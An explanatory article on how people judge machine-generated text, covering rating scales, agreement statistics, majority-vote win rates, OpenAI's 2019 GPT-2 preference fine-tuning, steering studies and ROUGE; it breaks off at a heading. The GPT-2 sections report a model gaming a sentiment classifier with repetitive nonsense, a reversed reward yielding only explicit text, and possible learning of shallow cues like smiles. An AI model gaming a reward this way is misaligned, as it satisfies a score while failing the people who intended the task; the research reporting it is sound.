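# Human evaluation of machine-generated text: how people judge sentiment, descriptiveness and credibility, and when their judgements are unreliable

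## How people judge generated text and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of machine-generated text, people read what a language model has written and judge how happy it sounds, how vivid it is, or whether they believe it, or they pick which of two versions they prefer. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it generate text. Researchers use people's judgements to compare models, companies use them to help decide whether to release one, and developers train models on them.

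Automatic scores are faster and cheaper than human evaluation, but they have not replaced it. In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation and found that 34% to 42% of the papers from each year since 2018 mentioned human evaluation, with no clear trend.

Many of these evaluations compare a base model with a fine-tuned one. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues an opening passage in whatever manner the passage suggests. Developers make a fine-tuned model by training the base model further, on a smaller set of chosen texts or on human judgements, to change its writing in a particular way. OpenAI's 2019 style experiment, for instance, trained the model GPT-2 to write happier or more descriptive continuations. If readers consistently prefer one model's continuations, the extra training is the likely cause,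 because the two models are otherwise almost the same.

### Scoring one text or choosing between several

There are two main ways to ask for a judgement. On a rating scale, the rater (the person judging) reads one text and scores it, often from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the rater reads two or more texts and picks the best. Rating scales are more common. Schmidtová and colleagues found them in 28.7% of the human-evaluated papers of 2025, while ranking and pairwise comparison together appear in 13.2% of such papers across all years.

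The scale gives each text its own score, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of texts. The score is also meant to show how good a text is, whereas comparisons only rank texts, and even the better of two texts may be bad.

A 4 from one rater may not mean the same as a 4 from another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements rather than prose, reports average scores from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Another concern is that averaging assumes the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 4 to 5. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that organisers of early text-generation contests chose continuous scales because raters may not see the steps as equal.

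Raters also don't always repeat their own earlier scores. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers score 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They showed 180 of the terms to the same worker twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The worker gave a different score in 37% of these repeats, and the average change was 1.27 points. Scores changed more often when the gap was longer.

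Comparisons avoid most of this, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which text is happier. But comparing every pair among 3,207 terms would take more than five million judgements. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a shortcut, best-worst scaling, in which a worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. Those two answers determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two terms. A term's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

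To compare the reliability of best-worst scaling and a rating scale, researchers randomly split each method's judgements in half, scored the terms from each half separately and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, but best-worst scaling needed only about 30% as many judgements to reach 0.95. The gap was much wider on difficult material such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17, although there were only 83 of these phrases. The results may apply only in part to longer texts, because participants never had to compare four whole stories at once.

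van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, raise a further doubt about the case for comparisons. The studies that favour them mostly pit them against a single rating question. Asking several questions about the same quality might make scales just as reliable, but van der Lee and colleagues knew of no test of this.

Preferences from comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and they can change with the set of options shown. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) discusses both effects, mainly with language models as judges. For human raters, *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) warns that a mediocre system's output can look much better next to a bad system's.

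The order in which raters see texts affects their judgements in either kind of task, because raters tire, improve with practice, and are influenced by the texts they have just read. If the fine-tuned model's text always came second, raters might prefer it only because of its position. Showing the texts in every possible order would cancel this effect, but even four texts have 24 possible orders, and van der Lee and colleagues consider a random order sufficient in most cases.

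### Win rates and majority votes

The usual summary of a set of comparisons is the win rate, the share in which raters prefer one model's text to another's. If there are no ties, 50% means no overall preference. A win rate depends on the opponent, so 80% against a weak model may be less impressive than 55% against a strong one. It also doesn't measure how much better the preferred text is, so a model that is slightly better in most comparisons will have a higher win rate than one that is much better in the rest.

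Researchers often put each pair of texts to three raters and count the majority's choice as the result. This changes the number. Suppose each rater independently prefers the fine-tuned model's text with probability p. All three prefer it with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance that it wins the vote is the sum:

3p² − 2p³

If each reader independently has a 75% chance of preferring a model's text, a majority vote of three readers gives it an 84% win rate, though no reader likes the text any better. Majority voting leaves a 50% preference unchanged and lowers anything below that, turning 25% into about 16%. Win rates from majority votes and single votes are therefore different quantities, and comparing them directly favours a winning model that was scored by majority vote.

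The formula also assumes that p is the same for every pair of texts, but in practice it varies. If all raters prefer the fine-tuned text on half of the pairs and split evenly on the other half, individual raters choose it 75% of the time. Majorities also choose it 75% of the time, because they prefer it on all of the first half and on half of the second. Calculating individual preferences from a published majority win rate therefore requires knowing how the votes fell on each pair.

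### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement of the same text. The raw percentage can be badly misleading, because raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of the items fall into one of two categories. Two raters who assigned the categories at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of items, so raw agreement of 90% would be worse than guessing.

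The remedy is to ask how much of the agreement that guessing leaves available the raters actually reached:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would give, and a negative value is worse than guessing. In this invented example, two raters label 20 stories as happy or not happy.

| | Second rater: happy | Second rater: not happy | Total |
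|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: happy | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| First rater: not happy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 12 of the 20 stories, 9 "happy" and 3 "not happy", so raw agreement is 0.60. The first rater says "happy" 80% of the time and the second 50%. If both were guessing at those rates, they would agree on "happy" with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and on "not happy" with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, for a total of 0.50. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

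That calculation is Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha instead uses everyone's labels pooled together, regardless of who gave them. In the example, 26 of the 40 labels are "happy", which, with a small correction for sample size, gives a chance agreement of 0.53 and an alpha of 0.14. Alpha is lower than kappa here because the first rater tends to choose "happy", and only kappa includes that individual tendency in its estimate of chance.

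The example shows that the two coefficients can differ even when two raters sort items into categories with no missing data. James's *Counting on Consensus*, a 2026 review of agreement measures, wrongly describes them as mathematically equivalent in that case. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha is instead close to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the labels.

Alpha is also more flexible than kappa, which in its original form takes only two raters and unordered categories. Alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can treat a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Treating scores as ordered in this way can change the result a lot. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five raters judged from 40 newspaper articles how likely a political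 challenger was to win, on a scale from 0 to 3. Alpha was 0.76 with the scores in order and 0.48 with the same scores as unordered categories, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state how the scale was handled.

Levels of agreement are often described with labels such as "moderate" and "substantial", but James points out that the thresholds for these labels are not universally accepted. In a sample of 89 conference papers from 2018, van der Lee and colleagues found that only 12.5% of those with a human evaluation reported agreement, mostly with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5. They recommend reporting the raw percentage of agreement alongside the corrected coefficient.

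A win rate measures which text raters prefer overall, so it can be sound even when the coefficient, which measures their agreement about particular pairs, is low. If every rater has a 75% chance of preferring the fine-tuned text on every pair, two raters agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If the researchers randomise the sides and record each choice as "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and the coefficient is only 0.25. If they record the same choices as "fine-tuned" or "base", chance agreement is itself 62.5% and the coefficient is zero. The preference is real in both cases, and a few hundred comparisons would establish it.

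### Averages, internal consistency and validity

Some published reliability coefficients are very high for judgements that seem subjective, often because they describe an average over many raters. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, examined a well-known dataset in which 13 people scored 353 pairs of words for similarity of meaning, from 1 to 10. The reliability of a single rater's scores, meaning how closely they would match if the rating were repeated, was 0.59. For the average of all 13 raters, it was 0.95. Wong and Paritosh then checked these results with two new sets of ratings and found 0.57 for single raters and 0.94 for the averages.

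Nobody in the larger panel has become more perceptive. One rater is a little high on a given pair and another a little low, and in the average these quirks mostly cancel, while the real differences between word pairs remain. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Even a low r of 0.2 rises to 0.83 with 20 raters when their scores are averaged. A high figure means that another panel from the same population would produce similar averages. The people on the panel may still disagree, and the average may match almost no one's opinion, as when half of the readers love a story and half hate it. Wong and Paritosh therefore ask researchers to report both figures. They knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes.

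A researcher may ask each rater several questions about one quality, because a single question rarely captures something as complicated as fluency. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, measures internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to those questions correlate. Internal consistency is separate from agreement between raters. If one reader scores a news story 2, 2 and 3 out of 10 on three related questions and another scores it 9, 9 and 8, each reader is consistent but the two disagree completely. Some researchers also apply Cronbach's alpha across raters, treating each person as a question. Hayes and Krippendorff accept this as a measure of how reliable the average is, but object to reading it as agreement, since a rater who always scores three points higher than everyone else doesn't lower it.

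The layout of a questionnaire can also raise internal consistency, so a set of questions may appear to measure a single quality partly because of how they were presented. Van der Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers about separate qualities of a text correlated more strongly when raters saw all the questions at once.

All of these figures concern reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. No agreement coefficient can establish validity, which is whether the measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. If every rater answers a question about vividness by picking the longer text, agreement will be excellent, but the researchers will have measured length rather than vividness. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement because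 hurried people fall back on the same shortcuts.

### Sentiment, descriptiveness and credibility as targets

The risk to validity depends on what raters are asked. Sentiment and descriptiveness are about the text, so a rater can point to the words that make a passage cheerful or to the colours and sounds that make it descriptive. Raters have different thresholds for these labels, but they are judging the same evidence. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, a worker's sentiment scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with the mean of everyone else's, and the final scores correlated at 0.94 and 0.96 with those from two earlier studies. However, the experiment used only words and short phrases. A story can describe sad events in a warm tone, and two raters may then disagree because one is judging the events and the other the tone.

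Judgements of credibility depend on the reader as well as the text. Whether someone believes a report that a local factory is closing depends partly on the prose, but also on what that person knows about the factory and how far they trust the press. Two careful readers can both understand the report correctly and still disagree about whether to believe it. A false story can get a high credibility score, so the score may be a valid measure of belief but not of truth. The credibility index, a 1-to-10 score that researchers applied to news stories by GPT-2, combines ratings of how believable, accurate and clear a story is, so it mixes judgements of the writing with judgements of the facts.

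### Error or real difference

The older view treats disagreement as a defect in the data. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave something unstated, describes the standard practice as removing disagreement through majority vote, adjudication or task design that maximises agreement. There are good reasons for this. Raters misread instructions and click carelessly, and the workers who changed their own scores in 37% of repeats had presumably not changed their opinion of the word.

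The rival view is that much disagreement reflects real differences between readers, or real ambiguity in the text. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the rise of this view and cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another, a question that seems to have a right answer. Raters still disagreed as the number of ratings grew, and noise alone could not explain it. For judgements of which text is better, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets of human preferences. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases, which leaves more than a fifth of all examples where they disagreed for other reasons.

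Raters of the same dataset can disagree both because they hold different beliefs and because they answer inconsistently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what a rater believes the right answer to be from how consistently the rater expresses that belief. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same people again after a delay. A rater who changes answers is adding noise, while one who repeats an unpopular answer probably believes it. Few evaluations do this. For those that don't, James recommends publishing the spread of answers along with the agreement coefficient, so that others can at least see where raters disagreed.

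The case for a single right answer is strongest for sentiment in short, plain phrases, where raters mostly agree and the exceptions look like mistakes. It is much weaker for credibility. If 60% of readers believe a news story and 40% do not, there is no correct verdict for a bigger panel to find. The result to report is the split itself, which majority votes among three raters would distort to roughly 65 to 35.

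## Sentiment and descriptiveness: fine-tuned GPT-2 against its base model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI experiment on style in which human judgements both trained a language model and tested the result. No formula measures happiness or descriptiveness well, so the researchers paid people to choose between texts, trained a model to predict the choices, and then trained GPT-2 to write texts that this model scored highly. They did this separately for each quality. Developers later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn base models into chat assistants.

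### The task and its instructions

Each item began with an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. GPT-2 added up to 24 more tokens, and the researchers cut the continuation at a full stop, so raters read a few short sentences at most. The base model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that the researchers had already trained to predict text from the same books, so both models in the comparison were adapted to fiction.

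A rater read the excerpt with four continuations and picked the best one. Offering four lets the rater judge more texts for each reading of the excerpt. One pick settles three of the six possible pairs but leaves the order of the other three texts unknown. Best-worst scaling, which also asks for the worst text, would settle five pairs with one extra answer.

For sentiment, raters had to choose the "most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood implied by the events. They had no rule for cases where tone and events conflict. They had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, however positive it was.

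For descriptiveness, raters chose the "most vividly descriptive" continuation, judging both the number of physical details and how vivid they were. The best texts would give a strong sense of how a scene looks, sounds or smells. Abstract facts, such as a character's inheritance, did not count.

Raters also learned from about 50 comparisons (about 100 elsewhere in the paper) that the researchers had judged themselves. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the written instructions therefore don't completely define the task. Raters learned part of what "happy" meant from the examples, so a team that repeated the experiment with only the instructions might get different judgements.

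### How choices became a reward model

The second model, the reward model, reads an excerpt and a continuation and produces a single number, r. It learns from the raters' choices through a formula called the softmax, which turns the scores of the four texts into probabilities:

P(rater picks text b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

Here exp(r) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power r. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The formula then gives the first text a 61% chance of being the rater's choice, the second 22%, and the last two 8% each. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

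loss = −log P(the text that the rater picked)

The loss is 0.49 if the rater picks the first text and 2.49 if the rater picks the third. If the rater picks the third, training will raise that text's score and lower the others. The paper prints the loss without its minus sign, which must be a misprint, because reducing the printed quantity would make the raters' choices less likely.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four leaves every probability unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving the base model's texts an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. A text that scores 2 is two standard deviations happier than the base model's average.

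Unlike a majority vote, the formula also lets the reward model represent divided opinion as a small difference in scores. If 60% of raters prefer one text and 40% prefer another, the loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities are also 60% and 40%, which puts the two scores only 0.4 apart. However, GPT-2's training then favours whichever text scores higher, so over many rounds the minority's taste still tends to lose out.

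### Why coherence needed a penalty

Raters judged only style, so training GPT-2 on their scores alone would reward any string of words that raised the score, whether or not it made sense. The researchers showed this by replacing the reward model with an automatic sentiment classifier. GPT-2 soon produced almost the same string after every excerpt, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such texts 99.97% positive.

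To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

reward = r − β × log(probability under the fine-tuned model / probability under the base model)

If the fine-tuned model is ten times as likely as the base model to write a continuation, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The base model would almost never write "easily easily easily", so the penalty is very large for a model that often writes it. With this penalty, training would ideally make each continuation's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r / β). Happy texts become more common, but a text that the base model would almost never write stays very rare unless its score is extremely high.

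The researchers adjusted β during training to keep the average drift near a target of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. (A nat is a unit based on the natural logarithm.) A drift of 10 nats means that a typical continuation from the fine-tuned model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the base model, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

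The penalty also served to preserve some variety in GPT-2's writing and to keep the texts close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores were most reliable. It was part of the definition of the task too, since Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the texts coherent and on topic.

It was an imperfect substitute for asking people. In one printed sample, a character named Ailia looks behind her to check that no one is following. The fine-tuned model continues with "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." The sentence is vivid, and a rater who followed the instructions could choose it even though nobody called Kaya appears in the excerpt.

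### An 88% win rate and what it measures

The researchers ran the final test on 1,024 new excerpts. Raters again saw four continuations of each excerpt, this time two from each of two models, in random order. Three raters judged each excerpt, and a model won if most of them picked either of its texts. The table shows how often the winner was a model fine-tuned on 5,000 human choices, all among texts from the base model.

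| Opponent of the model trained on 5,000 choices | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on an automatic sentiment classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Model trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| Model trained on 5,000 choices collected during training | 50% | 48% |

Inverting the majority-vote formula gives a rough estimate that a single rater would pick a fine-tuned text about 78% of the time for sentiment and 76% for descriptiveness. This assumes that raters are independent and that the chance is the same for every excerpt. If the chance varies between excerpts, as it probably does, the true figures could only be higher, up to 89% for sentiment and 88% for descriptiveness.

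Each comparison showed two texts from each model, so a single poor text did little harm to the stronger model's result. The results would probably be somewhat closer if people had compared one text from each model.

With 1,024 excerpts, the sampling error on the 88% is only about two percentage points either way. The results in the last two rows are within about three points of 50%, so they give no good evidence that four times as many choices helped. Training the same model again with different random numbers can change the result noticeably, and this is a larger source of uncertainty. Ziegler and colleagues omitted error bars because they had no estimate of this variation. The 88% is therefore reliable for the model they tested but less certain for the method.

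The printed samples suggest what raters were responding to. They include nine sentiment continuations from each model, three for each of three randomly chosen excerpts. Some form of the word "smile" appears in seven of the nine from the fine-tuned model and in none from the base model. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police counter. The base model continues with routine greetings, while in all three fine-tuned versions an officer smiles at them. The fine-tuned continuations read as happier, but the samples don't show whether GPT-2 had learned to write happier scenes in general or had mostly learned to add one reliable sign of happiness.

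Descriptiveness shows a similar pattern. All nine of the fine-tuned model's printed continuations mention a part of the body, usually eyes, hands or a head, and none describes a smell. One of them, about keeping "my eyes open and my head clear", describes nothing physical. Nine texts are too few to show that the model does this consistently. But it could have won just as often by learning a narrow version of descriptiveness, because each rater saw only four texts at a time and had no way to notice repetition across the full set.

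### Low agreement on the texts, high agreement on the model

Raters often disagreed about which text was best. During data collection, 5% of the questions went to five different raters each. Two of the paper's authors later answered the same 100 of these questions. The table gives the results for sentiment. Chance agreement is 25% because each question had four options.

| Who was compared | Picked the same text | Corrected for chance |
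|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% (±2) | 0.17 |
| An author and a rater | 44% (±5) | 0.25 |
| Two authors | 62% (±5) | 0.49 |

The body of the paper gives 38% as the agreement between authors and raters, but the appendix table gives it as the agreement between pairs of raters. The table is probably right, because the body's corresponding figure for summaries also matches the table's row for pairs of raters. The paper gives no agreement figure for descriptiveness, so there is no direct evidence that raters agreed on what "vivid" meant.

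The two authors designed the task and presumably understood it the same way, but they still chose different texts 38% of the time. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the texts, which were often about equally happy. The rest of the gap, from 0.49 down to 0.17, probably reflects carelessness and different readings of the instructions, but the data can't separate the two.

The agreement of 0.17 is compatible with the 88% win rate because the two figures come from different sets of texts. The researchers measured agreement only on questions in which the base model had written all four continuations. Choosing the happiest of four routine police greetings is close to guessing. In the final test, two of the four texts came from a model trained to write happier text, so raters had a much clearer difference to judge.

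The win rate also differs from the agreement table in how it treats two raters who choose different texts from the same model. The table records a disagreement, but the win rate counts two votes for that model. Suppose each rater picks a fine-tuned text 78% of the time and has no preference between texts from the same model. Each fine-tuned text then has a 39% chance of being picked and each base text 11%. Two such raters would pick the same text only 33% of the time, less than the 38% in the table, but a majority of three would favour the fine-tuned model on about 88% of excerpts.

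The noisy choices were also good enough for training, because careless errors mostly cancel out over 5,000 choices. The reward model still learns the errors that raters share, because those don't cancel out.

### Ratings, benchmark questions and a shared workforce

In an earlier version of the experiment, raters scored each text from 1 to 10. In principle a score carries more information than a choice among four, but the researchers abandoned scoring partly because even good raters used the scale differently, so their scores needed adjusting. Raters' standards also drifted during training as they got used to the new model's texts.

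Scores also made it easier to cheat. If most texts get a 7 or an 8, a worker who types 7 every time without reading will look fairly accurate. With four options in random order, a worker who doesn't read will be right only a quarter of the time.

Scale AI, which supplied the raters, relied on this kind of check. It trained a small group of trusted raters on the task and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark questions into its freelancers' work and removed those who did badly. The freelancers could not tell the benchmark questions apart at first, but the questions became recognisable as GPT-2 changed during training, because they still contained the base model's texts.

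Benchmark questions are good at catching people who click at random or misread the instructions. They are less useful for hard cases, because a question qualifies only if trusted raters agree on it. The filter may also have removed careful people whose idea of happiness differed from the trusted group's. Even after filtering, two raters agreed only 38% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it. A high win rate shows that the model has learned to please these raters, but their judgements may not capture what the researchers wanted. If raters tend to pick any text that mentions a smile, the model will learn to mention smiles, and the same raters will prefer its text in the evaluation. The researchers printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves. A stronger check would have been to test the model with people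 who had never seen the instructions or the example comparisons, but the paper reports no such test.

The problem would affect the 77% win over the classifier-trained model more than the 88% win over the base model. The winning model was trained on raters' own idea of a happy text, while the classifier-trained model was not.

### A sign error and the bottom of the scale

During one training run, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so GPT-2 learned to write whatever scored worst. The mistake also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing natural language instead of the nonsense that a reversed reward alone would normally produce. Raters had followed a rule that sexually explicit text was strongly negative, and GPT-2 soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when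 training had finished.

The accident also showed that the lowest point on this "sentiment" scale was offensive text, with sadness somewhere above it. The reward model had combined how happy a text is and whether it is acceptable into one number. This did little harm when GPT-2 was trained towards high scores, because text at the top of the scale was both happy and inoffensive. But the scores would not have been a valid measure of sadness for a study of sad writing.

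Raters also had no way to report a problem, because they had to pick one of the four texts even if they found them all appalling. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop a training run, much as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord when they see a fault.

### A sentiment classifier in place of raters

The researchers tested whether a program could replace the raters by measuring happiness as well as people do. They trained GPT-2 using as its reward the score from a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to predict whether a review is positive or negative. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one for 77% of excerpts, which corresponds to roughly 69% for an individual rater.

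The samples suggest why the classifier did worse. After a tense scene in which a woman rises calmly to face a man named Gunnar, the classifier-trained model generates "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In another sample, a character says that he loves a story and that the listener should read it again. Both sound like positive product reviews. The classifier had learned to recognise positivity only as a writer's approval of something, but a story is happy when good things happen to the people in it.

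The comparison shows that a classifier can be accurate on the texts it was trained on and still be a poor guide to a different kind of text. The extreme case is the nonsense that it rated 99.97% positive. Amazon customers don't write like that, so the training data had no examples that would have taught the classifier to give such text a low score. A classifier trained on labelled fiction might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't show that classifiers in general are worse than raters.

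The classifier was more useful for studying the method itself, because its score for every text was known. The researchers could simulate a rater who always chose the text with the higher score and check how many choices a reward model needed. A smaller version of GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. With real people, the win rate stopped improving at about 5,000 choices. Human ideas of happiness may be easier to learn, or win rates may be too coarse to detect further gains.

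### Do classifiers and people agree about newer models?

Recent experiments suggest that automatic scores agree well with people's judgements of whether a method makes texts happier or sadder on average. Agreement about individual texts varies widely with the scoring program. None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026, and most used small open models.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) ran the largest human test, in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, instead of fine-tuning. They calculated how the activity for joyful texts, for example, differs on average from the activity for other texts, then added that difference at eight strengths, starting from zero. The model was a variant of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The 190 participants, all native English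 speakers, scored each text they read on six emotions from 0 to 7 and on how comprehensible it was. Each participant read the texts for one prompt, so ten people judged each text.

Readers noticed the steering for five of the six emotions. Between no steering and the strongest steering, average disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Joy started higher, at 2.57, peaked at 4.63 and then fell to 3.83. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18.

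An emotion classifier gave similar results. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.985 for disgust and 0.813 for joy but only 0.157 for surprise, and the average over the six emotions was 0.776. (The paper's abstract describes this as agreement on quality, but the calculation uses the emotion ratings.) These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because each one compares just eight pairs of averages, one for each strength. If both sets of averages rise steadily, they will correlate strongly even if the classifier and the readers disagree about most of the individual texts.

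Readers' ratings and the classifier's scores differed in some of the detailed results. Readers found some joy in the unsteered texts, but the classifier's joy score for them was close to zero. When the researchers steered texts towards anger, readers reported more anger but also more disgust and sadness, while the classifier's anger score barely moved and its disgust score rose sharply. This is partly because the classifier divides a total of 100% among the emotions, so more of one leaves less for the others, whereas a reader can give a text high scores for both anger and disgust.

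Individual readers also differed a great deal. For the five emotions that responded to steering, reliability was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single reader's scores and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten readers. For surprise, it was 0.05 for a single reader and 0.28 for the average of ten.

Diallo and colleagues also asked their raters how comprehensible the texts were, which OpenAI's raters never judged. Texts stayed comprehensible up to a steering strength of about 0.15. Beyond that, they became harder to follow, even though disgust and fear were still getting stronger. A researcher who asked only about emotion would have chosen a setting that damages the writing. Asking separately about clarity is a more direct safeguard than a drift penalty, because it shows how much coherence is lost with each gain in emotion.

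In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human and GPT-4o scores for individual texts. For their main results, they used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to score emotional expression from 0 to 100. As a check, two people with training in language technology scored ten texts for each of eight emotions. On average, the two people's scores correlated at 0.826 with each other, and GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.752 with the mean of the two people's scores. These averages are encouraging, but ten texts per emotion are too few to rank the emotions reliably. Sadness had the weakest match, at 0.574, but the true value could lie almost anywhere between zero and 0.9.

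Surprise had the strongest match in this experiment, at 0.890, but the weakest in the work by Diallo and colleagues. That weak match probably has the same explanation as OpenAI's low agreement figure. Steering had failed to make the Llama texts more surprising, so readers and the classifier had little real variation to detect, and what remained was mostly noise. Low agreement on very similar texts is weak evidence that people can't judge the quality in question.

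Other tests use sentiment transfer, in which a model rewrites a positive sentence as a negative one or the reverse. For English, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that a trained sentiment classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's. The classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, which can't express degrees of sentiment, but this explains little of the gap, because GPT-4 still reached 0.89 when limited to yes or no.

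Not all language models are good evaluators, however. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.16 on the same English texts, and slightly negative correlations for Hindi and Bengali. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025), a much larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.46 on rewritten Yelp reviews and between 0.25 and 0.63 on other kinds of rewriting, such as simplifying a text or making it more formal.

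Pauli and colleagues report that a trained classifier is still the usual way to measure how much a rewrite changes style. They point out that it needs labelled examples of every style and doesn't measure how much the style changed. The second weakness matters most when two models both succeed and the question is which text is happier, as it was for OpenAI's raters.

Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, measured emotion with a classifier alone. They tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions with a given emotion, either by rewording the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on 96 examples. On a scale where 1 means that the classifier always detected the intended emotion, the best prompt scored 0.785, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's 0.743. The emotion score didn't reflect how often the fine-tuned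 model repeated phrases such as "I am so angry that I can't remember it". The researchers found this problem by reading the answers and checking separate measures of vocabulary. Human readers might well have preferred the prompted answers by a much wider margin, and Sahler and Jentzsch recommend adding human evaluation.

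## Summaries: when human raters and ROUGE disagreed

Researchers can compare a generated summary with one that a person wrote for the same text, which they cannot do for happiness or vividness. They usually use ROUGE, an automatic score from 2004 based on the words and word sequences the two summaries share. Ziegler and colleagues evaluated GPT-2's summaries with both ROUGE and paid raters like those they had used for style. The systems ranked differently on the two measures, and there were reasons to distrust both.

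### How ROUGE scores a summary

Suppose a person's summary, the reference, is "The nurse thanked the doctor", and a model writes "The doctor thanked the nurse". There are three common versions of the score:

- ROUGE-1 counts single words. All five words of the reference are in the model's summary, so the score is 5/5, or 1.00.
- ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The reference has four pairs, and the model's summary contains three of them (all except "nurse thanked"), for a score of 0.75.
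- ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order, allowing gaps. Here that is "the … thanked the", three words out of five, or 0.60.

Recall is the share of the reference's words that the summary contains, and precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference. The two can differ when the texts have different lengths. Most papers report a combination of them, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), multiplied by 100.

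The model's sentence gets high scores although it reverses who thanked whom. "A physician received thanks from one of his nurses" is much closer in meaning but scores zero on all three versions, because it has no word in common with the reference. ROUGE also doesn't use the original article, so if the reference contains a mistake, a summary that repeats it will score higher, and no summary can score better than the reference.

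ROUGE scores also depend on the settings used. One option, stemming, strips word endings so that "thanks" matches "thanked" and "nurses" matches "nurse", which would raise the physician sentence's ROUGE-1 score from 0 to 29. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) found that stemming added 1.68 points to ROUGE-1 on a standard news test, while the five leading models differed by only 0.50 points on average. Only 20% of the 2,834 papers with ROUGE scores that Grusky reviewed gave enough detail to reproduce the calculation. ROUGE scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, but scores within one paper should be if they were all calculated with the same settings.

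### Two measures, two rankings

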